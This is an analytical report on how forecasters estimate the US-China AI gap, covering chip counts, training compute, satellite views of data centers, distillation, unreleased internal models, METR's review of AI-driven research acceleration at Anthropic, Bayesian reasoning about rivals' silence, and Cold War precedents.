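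Analysts can also estimate how much computation a released model needed from its size and training data. A common approximation is six operations per parameter for every token, which is a word or part of a word. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. The model uses an average of 48 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 35 trillion tokens, so it needed about 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 operations. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 chips of the likely type could do this in about 33 days. Meituan's claim is therefore feasible, but outsiders can't confirm it because the company hasn't disclosed how long the run took or how efficiently it used the chips.

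### How many chips China has

The usual unit for counting AI chips is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. The most complete public count for China is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which adds up four channels:

| Channel | Median (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
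| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented remotely | 1.0 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Legal imports are the firmest figure because Nvidia and AMD are listed companies, and analysts can work out their Chinese sales from financial filings.

Chinese production depends largely on Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer. An analyst who knows how many silicon wafers go into a factory still has to estimate the yield, the share of chips that work. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) cites a reported yield of 40 percent for Huawei's AI chips, up from 20 percent a year earlier. An analyst still using the older figure would have missed half the output. Published counts for 2024 differ even more. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put Huawei's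 shipments at 507,000, most of them of the 910B model, while Epoch AI cited a report of 200,000 910Bs. For 2025 the two agree on about 800,000 chips.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will ship, and the upper end of the range is 6 percent. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor. An analyst who counted only processors would risk repeating the V-1 error. Epoch AI therefore estimated each memory supply separately and concluded that half of Huawei's 2026 chips will use a slower type of memory.

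Chip smuggling leaves traces in court cases and news reports. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found allegations covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It guessed that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling comes to light, with a median of 25 percent. It also made a second estimate from the number of sellers in China and the quantities they handle, and combined the two to get a median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One new case can change such estimates substantially. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a plot to divert servers made by the American company Supermicro.

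Trade statistics provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Renting is the largest channel through which Chinese companies get access to advanced chips, and its size is the least certain. US law restricts the sale of these chips to China but generally allows Chinese companies to use them remotely in other countries. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all use data centers in Southeast Asia, which an analyst who counts only chips in China would miss. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would say.

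This also explains why published figures for China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5 to 14 percent. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. It puts the compute that has ended up in China since 2022 at about 10 percent. ChinaTalk's total, which includes rented chips, is 14 percent of a world stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents.

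The American share is much larger by any definition. Epoch AI calculates that about 72 percent of the compute has ended up in the United States, and that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71 percent of the world total. Seventy-two percent of the same world stock is about 14 million H100-equivalents. That is five times ChinaTalk's median estimate for China, or three to eight times across ChinaTalk's range.

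A single policy decision could change this ratio. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 counts as roughly one H100-equivalent, so these sales would double ChinaTalk's estimate.

### Data centers from above

Satellite images help show where the chips are and when they start running. Almost all of a data center's electricity turns into heat, so analysts measure the cooling equipment to infer how much power the site uses. Epoch AI notes that a whole site typically uses about 1.3 times as much power as its computers alone. Analysts can then estimate the number of chips by dividing the computers' power by the power used by each chip of the type likely installed.

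At Horinger, analysts at Epoch AI looked for water vapor above the cooling towers and for spinning fans, which leave colored streaks in the images. Cars parked in front of one building also suggested that it had opened. The analysts estimated that the site had 42 megawatts of computing equipment in June 2025, 87 in May 2026 and 170 in August, enough for about 81,000 H100-equivalents. They expected 216 megawatts by late December, based on a local government notice about another finished building. In November, the site had only about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

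Critics of this method doubt that it would catch a rival trying to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that about 500 data centers worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and that a developer could spread a training run across several ordinary-looking ones. Computing per watt also rises by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so a site using the same power can conceal about 2.6 times as much computing after two years. The paper recommends tracking chips from the factory instead. Because capacity can be hidden, satellite counts are best read as lower bounds, which is how staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat data on verified Chinese systems.

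Images also can't show what chips are used for. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, about half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek reportedly intends to use the chips for inference, which means running finished models for users, but from above the site might look like preparation for an enormous training run.

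### How the errors combine

Suppose an analyst knows each of the four terms in the formula only to within a factor of two. Because the terms are multiplied, it is easiest to count errors in doublings. Each term may be off by one doubling in either direction. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the typical combined error is the square root of the sum of the squares:

√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2 doublings, or a factor of 4

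If all four errors lean the same way, they add up to 4 doublings, or a factor of 16. For an estimate of 10^25 operations, the true figure could then be anywhere from 6 × 10^23 to 1.6 × 10^26, compared with 2.5 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25 if the combined error were a factor of 4.

Errors of this size are realistic. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 Ascend 950DT chips could complete a training run on the scale of Kimi K3 in 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days. Uncertainty about utilization and lost time alone produces that range, because the chips and the size of the run are held fixed. The errors may also be linked. A developer that conceals half its chips may also conceal how long it ran them, and an analyst who believes Huawei's advertised speeds may believe its utilization figures too.

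Errors compound less when estimates are added than when they are multiplied. ChinaTalk's total is the sum of four channels. Its range of 1.8 to 4.8 million comes from adding all the low ends and all the high ends, so it covers the case where every error is in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the range would be roughly 2.2 to 4 million. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident in its total only to within an order of magnitude, because its ranges for smuggled and rented chips are partly guesses.

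The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If training runs grow at that pace, a fourfold error equals 14 months of progress, and a sixteenfold error equals 28 months. Input estimates are far too coarse to measure a lag of six months. They are better for setting upper limits and for detecting early that a rival will soon be able to train a much larger model.

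### Budgets and people

Spending is a less reliable guide than chips, particularly government spending. Recorded Future estimates, with only low confidence, that China's central government spends several billion dollars a year on AI research. It also estimates that government guidance funds, which combine public and private capital, invest about $16 billion a year in companies that probably work on AI. A figure for Chinese state spending on AI could be $3 billion or $20 billion a year, depending on whether it includes these funds.

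Part of the disagreement is about definitions and would remain even if Beijing published everything. The US government publishes its budget, which for 2025 earmarked $11.2 billion for research on AI and information technology. Counting only AI programs outside the main defense agencies leaves $2.8 billion. For China, analysts must also decide whether to include provincial and city subsidies, such as Hangzhou's vouchers for computing power, and whether money for chip factories counts as AI spending. Some figures are amounts the government has set aside for a program, which may differ from what it spends.

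A dollar also buys different amounts of compute in the two countries. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on Nvidia's B300 buys 3.4 times as much raw computation as a dollar spent on Huawei's 950DT. Comparing budgets therefore understates the American advantage in compute, unless the Chinese money goes to smuggled or rented Nvidia chips.

Researchers are easier to count because many publish. Tsinghua University and Peking University had more papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, than any other institution in the world from 2021 to 2024. Even so, Recorded Future thinks the international talent pool favors the United States, though by a shrinking margin. These counts show that China has enough skilled people to compete at the frontier, but they don't show when a breakthrough happens, and companies often stop publishing their most important work.

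### DeepSeek's release in January 2025

The main objection to estimating progress from inputs is that inputs do not determine outputs. DeepSeek is the standard example. It released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on January 20, 2025. The company claimed that R1 beat OpenAI's o1 model on several benchmarks.

According to DeepSeek's technical report, training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that came to $5.576 million. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so the training would have taken about 57 days.

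The $5.6 million figure covered only the price of renting chips for V3's final training run, though many readers took it to be the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek had stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded salaries, the cost of buying the chips, and the later training that produced R1. Cunningham estimates that the final run may use a fifth or less of the compute in a whole development program. At that ratio, V3 would have cost at least $28 million in computing alone, which is still a small sum for a model near the frontier.

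Few people had expected the DeepSeek release. Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value the following week. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* recounts that senior policymakers from the Biden and Trump administrations and many leading AI developers said they were surprised. The release cast doubt on the common assumption that advanced models needed far greater resources. Yet there had been signs. In 2023, Chinese media had described DeepSeek's pursuit of AGI. SemiAnalysis had written about the company several times, and some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot by the fall of 2024.

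Better chip counts would not have prevented the surprise. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers legally bought about 116,000 H800s before the United States banned their sale in October 2023. DeepSeek's 2,048 were less than 2 percent of them. An analyst with a perfect count would have known that some Chinese company could do a training run of this size, but the surprise was how good a model DeepSeek got out of it. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs? (2026)* attributes part of the success to techniques that kept the chips busy despite their slow connections.

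Later evidence partly confirmed DeepSeek's account and partly undermined the popular reading of it. In September 2025, DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that the additional training for R1 had cost only about $294,000. But the company has since sought far more than a few thousand chips. In a leaked transcript of a July 2026 investor meeting, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, and it now plans to install ten times as many. US government and media reports also allege that it trained its latest model on advanced American chips that are banned from sale to China.

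### Efficiency and distillation

Efficient designs have since become common. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token. Cunningham estimates that its main training run took about a quarter of the 10^26 operations that a 2023 US executive order set as its reporting threshold. The estimate is shaky because Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used, so Cunningham substituted the figure for LongCat. Even so, an analyst who assumed that frontier models need 10^26 operations would have wrongly ruled out K3 as a frontier model.

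The 81,000 H100-equivalents at Huawei's Horinger site in August 2026 roughly match the record for a single site in August 2024, when a Google data center had 80,000. That puts Huawei's site two years behind, while the best Chinese models are about six months behind. The comparison is rough because Chinese developers also use other sites and chips abroad, but something has clearly allowed them to build better models than their domestic data centers would suggest.

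*2028* (2026), Anthropic's policy paper on competition with China, argues that Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones through talent, smuggled and rented American chips, and distillation. It describes developers opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. It also cites a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" on which the country's AI companies depend, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut that saves companies from building their own data pipelines.

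Anthropic is an interested party, because it competes with these companies and would benefit from tighter restrictions on them. But Recorded Future also finds evidence that Chinese companies have broken foreign platforms' rules to distill their models, so there is little doubt that this happens. Its importance is less certain, because none of these statements measures how much worse the Chinese models would be without it. Distillation also cannot fully account for models like LongCat, whose design works around the limited memory of Chinese chips, a problem Meituan could not have solved by distilling American models.

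### What compute still limits

Compute also limits how many training runs a developer can make. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips could complete a K3-scale training run in about five days, compared with 49 days for the same number of Huawei's 950DTs. A laboratory with the Nvidia chips could therefore make nine or ten runs in the time a laboratory with the Huawei chips made one. This difference is central to Anthropic's argument that developers find efficient methods by running experiments, so a company with more compute should also discover more of them. Anthropic expects the advantage to grow as AI models do more of the research themselves.

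A developer also needs chips to serve its users. Cunningham estimates that demand for DeepSeek's models is 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, not counting its free chatbot. A fleet of 16,000 Huawei chips could realistically process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day with the smaller version of V4, but only 3.1 to 4.8 trillion with the larger one. If demand is near 10 trillion, DeepSeek could serve everyone from this fleet only by using the smaller, weaker model. Limited capacity also reduces the income a developer can spend on more chips. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

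Chinese executives make similar complaints. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported in January that the country's technology leaders were lowering expectations of overtaking the United States. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said getting restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" impact. Executives who want those chips have a reason to emphasize the shortage, but their companies' heavy use of smuggled and rented hardware suggests that their complaints are sincere.

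Anthropic predicts that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it cut off Chinese developers' access to smuggled and rented chips and stopped distillation. It cites a study that puts the American advantage in compute at about 11 to 1 under stricter controls, while ChinaTalk's median implies roughly 5 to 1. The prediction is plausible because it lies between the present lag in models, about six months, and the two-year lag in data centers. But Anthropic assumes that Chinese developers owe most of their position to those two channels. If enforcement tightens and the lag in models grows toward two years, Anthropic will have been largely right. If the lag stays near six months despite tighter enforcement, efficient methods matter more than Anthropic assumes, and estimates based on chip counts will continue to overstate the American lead.

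## Giving most weight to what rivals withhold

Accurate chip counts and test results can still miss a finished model that its developer keeps to itself. Some analysts therefore treat released models as a selected sample. The developer decides which systems outsiders may test, and it may hold back the strongest because they are dangerous or more valuable for its own research than as products. On this view, a rival's best public model is only a lower limit on what the rival can do, and forecasters should give most weight to capabilities the rival may be withholding.

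This reasoning holds for a single developer, because withholding can only make a company look weaker than it is. Developers also shelve failures, but those don't change how good a company's best model is. The gap between two developers, however, may be larger or smaller than it looks, depending on which one withholds more.

### The same argument from both sides

Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese AI company Zhipu (now Z.ai), said at a summit in Beijing on January 10, 2026 that "our gap might still be widening", because American models are "mostly still closed-source", according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. He was responding to the view, held by some people, that China's open models were doing so well that they had overtaken American ones.

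The version in the press is a different, stronger claim. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) quotes Tang as saying that the United States has "many models that they have not released to the public". Outsiders can't download a closed model such as GPT-5.5, but anyone can pay to use it, so testers can measure it. They have no such access to an unreleased model.

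Eight months earlier, Michael Kuiken had said much the same about China. He sits on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up, and was speaking a few months after DeepSeek's surprise success. "I assume that their best is behind the curtain," he said, according to The Washington Times (2025). "We should assume that at all times."

Neither speaker named a hidden model. Tang's remark is a little more credible because it went against Tang's own interest. Zhipu had recently gone public, and its investors would rather have heard that China was catching up. Kuiken's remark supported the commission's recommendation of a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, which Kuiken said would cost an estimated $10 billion to $30 billion over several years.

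A rival government may still know about a model that a company withholds from the public. The Washington Times also reported that the company Gladstone AI interviewed laboratory researchers, intelligence officers and hackers, and concluded that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier laboratory. If so, Beijing may know more about America's internal models than Tang does.

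### How far internal models run ahead

Evidence that American companies hold back strong models has grown since Tang spoke. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The dates below come from scaling01, except for the leak, which Fortune (2026) reported.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff have access to Mythos Preview | 0 |
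| March 26 | A data leak reveals that the model exists | 30 |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces the model | 42 |
| June 9 | Anthropic launches Fable 5, which has about the same capability score | 105 |

scaling01 cautions that the staff may at first have used a different version from the one that Anthropic announced. The April announcement also didn't give the public access. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Anthropic refused to release the model publicly until it had safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a small set of companies. Outsiders were therefore unaware of Mythos Preview for a month, but most of them waited 15 weeks before they could use anything as capable.

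If American companies typically waited that long and Chinese companies waited only one month, the public lag would understate the real lag by about two and a half months. That figure is probably too high for an average, because Anthropic had an unusual reason to hold back Mythos Preview.

The size of the hidden step can also be estimated. scaling01 puts Mythos Preview at 161 on Epoch's scale, with a 90 percent range of 158 to 166. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released about a month before the announcement, scored above 155.5. The central estimate of the step is therefore at most 5.5 points, or about five months of progress at the American trend of 14 points a year. That is a substantial lead to hide, but it still leaves Anthropic at a broadly similar stage to its competitors.

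Companies can also release a model but withhold some of its abilities. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would soon release its Astra model broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers. Anyone who tested only the public version would underestimate the model's hacking ability, which is the area that worries governments most.

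Other internal models are never released. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 described one called Model 2, which staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* relates that Model 2 was only "somewhat more capable" than Mythos 5, and that the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. So a company can keep a model secret for reasons that have little to do with a breakthrough. Anthropic also admitted that its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models, so even the developer could not say exactly how far ahead Model 2 was.

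### What METR saw and could not publish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked more closely at a developer's internal work than any other outsider. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, reviewing internal data and holding about 15 interviews. Using Anthropic's own version of the capability index, they estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. When they included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

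Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. Including internal models rules out that reading and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The faster a company improves its models, the more progress a given delay hides. If it improves them at twice the old rate, a 15-week delay hides what used to be 30 weeks of progress. A follower still moving at the old rate would need 30 weeks to make the same progress.

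The public can't check most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of what the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions don't prove that Anthropic is hiding an extraordinary lead, because almost any company would keep even ordinary training methods from competitors. METR's staff did see the redacted material, and they report that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

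In one case, outsiders can compare a public statement with its private counterpart. Anthropic's August risk report told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but says the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public statement may have been true, but it left readers with a lower figure in mind than the company's own estimate.

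Outsiders can still learn a lot without the private evidence. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but saw only the public report. On November 6, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Four days later, the company announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

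Anthropic may not be typical. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reported in October that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its progress, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of its code changes. In late November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, describing AI that helps build its successors as a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true, for example if AI assistance had only made up for research getting harder. But a rival that read only one of them would have formed a very different view of the company depending on which one it read.

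### When the best models stay inside

The strongest claim about hidden American models came at the end of November. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources and reported that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. The sources are anonymous, and many worry about safety, which gives them a reason to stress how powerful the models are. The article doesn't include test scores or estimate the gap in months.

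However, proofs produced with the models support the sources, and outsiders can check these proofs even though they can't test the models. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped with hundreds of other proofs.

There is therefore good evidence that Anthropic had a hidden lead of a few months in the spring of 2026. The November evidence suggests a larger lead, but nobody has published a measurement of it.

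Rivals' hidden progress could grow further if companies stop releasing their best models. Mills reports that people inside and outside both companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. In the earlier example of forward and backward lags, the leader was 8 points ahead and gained 14 points a year, while the follower gained 10. Suppose the leader now stops releasing models but keeps improving them. After nearly ten months, the follower matches the leader's last public model, so the public gap is zero and journalists would report that the race was level. By then the leader has gained another 11 points in private, and the real backward lag has grown from about seven months to nearly ten.

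Companies also have an advantage in compute, which comparisons of models don't measure. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that developers run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do, so they could do far more even with the same model.

### Withheld Chinese models

Outsiders know much less about the Chinese side. Carlos Perez, of the security company TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China operates models that are not publicly available, so the real gap "may be smaller or larger" than public comparisons suggest. He named no model and cited no test result. Some hidden Chinese models must exist, since every developer finishes a model at least a short time before releasing it, but it is unclear whether any of them is much better than the public ones.

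China's habit of open release makes it less likely that its companies are hiding their best models, because they gain users and influence by giving models away. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) notes that people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times, and argues that this reach helps Beijing's bid to lead the writing of international AI rules. A company that hid its best model would give up some of that benefit.

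It would also fall behind its rivals in China. Tang described Chinese developers as constantly chasing one another, with the lead changing hands. He said only that "on that particular day, we were in front", referring to the day in July 2025 when Zhipu released GLM-4.5. With leads that short, a company that waits three months may find that others have already beaten its model.

Training a secret model also takes spare chips. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Qwen, told the same summit in January that serving customers already took up the vast majority of the company's compute, while American laboratories put huge amounts into next-generation research. But by August, Huawei's site at Horinger alone could in principle have trained a model with several times the compute of Kimi K3, so a shortage of chips no longer rules out a large secret model.

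This evidence suggests that companies are more likely to be delaying releases briefly than hiding a large lead. It reveals little about state or military projects, which would not need downloads or customers. There is almost no public evidence about the Chinese state's own progress, and forecasters should say so rather than infer it from the companies' record.

### What silence can reveal

A famous inference from silence concerns the atomic bomb. In 1940, the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered spontaneous fission, in which uranium nuclei split without being struck by anything. In early 1942, Flyorov went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response to the discovery, and he noticed that the leading American and British physicists in the field had stopped publishing on fission altogether. He concluded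 that they were working on a bomb in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

Flyorov was right. American physicists had begun to withhold fission papers in 1940 for fear of helping Germany. The inference worked because the silence was unusual. Physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939, the first year after its discovery, and then many authors in competing groups stopped publishing at the same time. They might have stopped because the war had drawn them into other work, such as radar, but that was less likely to silence a whole field. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the silence was 90 percent likely if a bomb program existed and 15 percent likely if it did not. The likelihood ratio is then 6, which raises an initial 30 percent probability of a bomb program to 72 percent.

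But Flyorov could infer from the missing papers only that the Americans were trying to build a bomb. In April 1942, nobody had built a working nuclear reactor, and the first one started up in Chicago that December. Stalin's spies had also been reporting on British bomb research since 1941, so Moscow didn't have to rely on the missing papers alone.

Silence from an AI company is much harder to read because it is normal. Companies often keep their methods secret, and several months can pass between major releases. A company may also stay quiet to avoid provoking its rivals into speeding up, whatever it has built. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30 percent probability that a rival holds a far stronger model than any it has released. Six months then pass without a release. The forecaster thinks this is 80 percent likely if the rival has such a model, and 60 percent likely if it doesn't. The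 likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.6, or 4/3, so:

new odds = 3/7 × 4/3 = 4/7

The new probability is 4/11, or about 36 percent. Half a year of silence has added six percentage points.

DeepSeek, for example, did not attend the January summit, for "reasons everyone knows". ChinaTalk's translators took this to mean that it was hard at work on a new model. They were right, and DeepSeek released V4 in April, but CAISI estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. As with the fission papers, outsiders could infer from the silence that work was under way, but not whether it was succeeding.

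A company's silence is more informative when the company usually shares its work. If a Chinese company that had always released its best models openly stopped doing so while still hiring and buying chips, that would deserve more attention than six months of silence from an American company that had announced a pause.

### A claim that every observation confirms

If a forecaster follows Kuiken's advice to assume a hidden lead "at all times," it is hard to see what evidence could count against one. The forecaster can treat the absence of a release as concealment, a weak model as a decoy, and a strong model as a sign that the rival has a stronger one in reserve. Because every outcome fits the assumption, the forecaster has made no prediction.

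Probability theory doesn't allow it. In the example above, silence raised the probability from 30 to 36 percent, so a release has to lower it. A release within six months was 20 percent likely if the rival had a far stronger model and 40 percent likely if it didn't. The ratio is 1/2, and the probability falls to about 18 percent. Before the six months began, the forecaster expected silence with a probability of 66 percent. The average of the two results, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the starting point:

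0.66 × 36.4% + 0.34 × 17.6% ≈ 30%

A forecaster may reasonably treat a strong release as evidence that a rival is withholding something stronger, as many people did after DeepSeek released R1. But then a weak release, or none, has to count as evidence against a strong hidden system.

scaling01 states the hidden-lead view in a form that can fail. Its explanation for Kimi K3's apparent catch-up in July 2026 is that Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back their most capable models. If the companies had released the new models they had presumably finished training, the argument runs, nobody would have spoken of a catch-up. That implies that the measured Chinese lag should jump when those models come out. If it barely moves, the hidden lead was small.

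Several other findings would count against a hidden lead:

| Finding | Why it counts | How a believer could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| After a long silence, the rival's new model is as far behind as its last one | A much stronger internal model would probably have improved the release | The rival released a weakened version |
| The rival distills the leader's public models on a large scale | A developer with a better model could learn from its own | A separate, secret team has the better model |
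| The rival's known chips are busy serving users | A large training run needs spare chips | The rival has chips nobody has counted |
| No unexpected results appear in mathematics, science or hacking | Strong models tend to leave visible results, as the Riemann proof did | The rival keeps the results secret too |

Someone who believes a rival is hiding a far stronger model can explain away any of these findings, but each explanation requires the rival to have kept another secret, and the more it has to hide, the harder that is. Mythos Preview leaked after 30 days. The findings should therefore lower the probability of a hidden model even when they don't rule it out. Suppose the rival in the example is caught distilling on a large scale, and a rival with a far stronger model is half as likely to do this as one without. The probability then falls from 36 percent to about 22 percent.

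### Planning for the worst case

A government can sensibly prepare for a hidden lead without believing that one exists. Suppose an unnoticed lead would cause a loss L, and a precaution that costs c would prevent it. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of a hidden lead, p, exceeds c/L. If the loss is 20 and the precaution costs 1, the threshold is 5 percent, and the government should act whether it thinks the probability is 22 percent or 36 percent. If the precaution costs 10, the threshold is 50 percent, and neither estimate justifies it.

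Better defenses against hacking are a cheap precaution that would protect a country from a rival's secret model and are also useful against criminals who use public ones. The case for giving most weight to what rivals withhold is strongest when a mistake would be impossible to reverse and the truth might emerge too late to act on. It is much weaker for a company that wants to skip safety tests to outrun a rival whose progress it can't see, because the company would definitely increase one danger to reduce another that may not exist.

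A worst case also needs a limit, which planners can base on the rival's chips. They might assume that China has used all of Horinger for a single secret training run, but not that it has trained a model for which it lacks the hardware. Without a limit, planners can always imagine a stronger rival and conclude that their budget is too small.

Analysts should also estimate how likely a hidden lead is without adjusting for how dangerous it would be. If an analyst raises the probability from 20 percent to 50 to be safe, and an official then adds a safety margin, the government has allowed for the same danger twice. An official who hears only "assume that their best is behind the curtain" can't tell whether the speaker thinks a hidden lead is likely or just too dangerous to miss.

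## Starting from how past rivalries and past estimates turned out

When an analyst can see little of a rival, new evidence only slightly changes the probability that the rival has a hidden lead, as with the half year of silence in the earlier example. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the starting probability. Past rivalries are the best source for it, because opened archives and defectors' accounts let historians compare what governments believed with what was true.

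Base rates also guard against overreacting to striking evidence. In 1954, US intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959, assuming it would develop them at an orderly pace. After an impressive Soviet air display in 1955, analysts raised the forecast to 400 for the Bison alone, one type of jet bomber. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*. The earlier forecast, which assumed ordinary progress, was more accurate than the one made after the display.

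Past rivalries can help forecasters estimate how soon a follower in an AI race is likely to catch up, and past estimates of hidden rivals can help them judge how wrong a new estimate is likely to be.

### How long technical leads lasted

| Achievement | Leader | Follower | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
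| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| AI model at about the level of GPT-5 | United States, August 2025 | China, April 2026 | 8 months |
| AI model at about the level of GPT-5.2 | United States, December 2025 | China, June 2026 | 6 months |

The AI rows use CAISI's comparisons, which are close to Epoch AI's average lag of seven months for 2023 to 2025.

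The American atomic lead would have lasted longer if the Soviet Union had worked alone. Burr (2009) notes that espionage saved Soviet scientists a year or two. They also knew from Hiroshima that a bomb could work, which Steury (2005) calls an incalculable advantage. AI developers who are behind have similar help. A released model shows them that a capability is possible, and distillation lets them train their own models on its outputs.

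The United States kept its lead in atomic weapons for several years after the Soviet Union first tested a bomb. The Soviet Union had only a handful of usable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. Similarly, a Chinese developer may match an American model's scores long before it has the chips to run as many copies.

The length of a lead can also depend on how one defines the achievement. The United States tested a hydrogen device in 1952, nine months before the Soviet Union did. But the American device was the size of a small building, while an aircraft could have carried the Soviet one, so the Soviet Union was ahead in building a deliverable weapon. The Soviet device used a cruder design, however, and the Soviet Union did not test a true two-stage hydrogen bomb until November 1955. Measured by that design, the American lead was three years.

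Followers have sometimes overtaken leaders. The Soviet Union announced the first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957. But the United States had an ICBM ready for use in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet one went on duty, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

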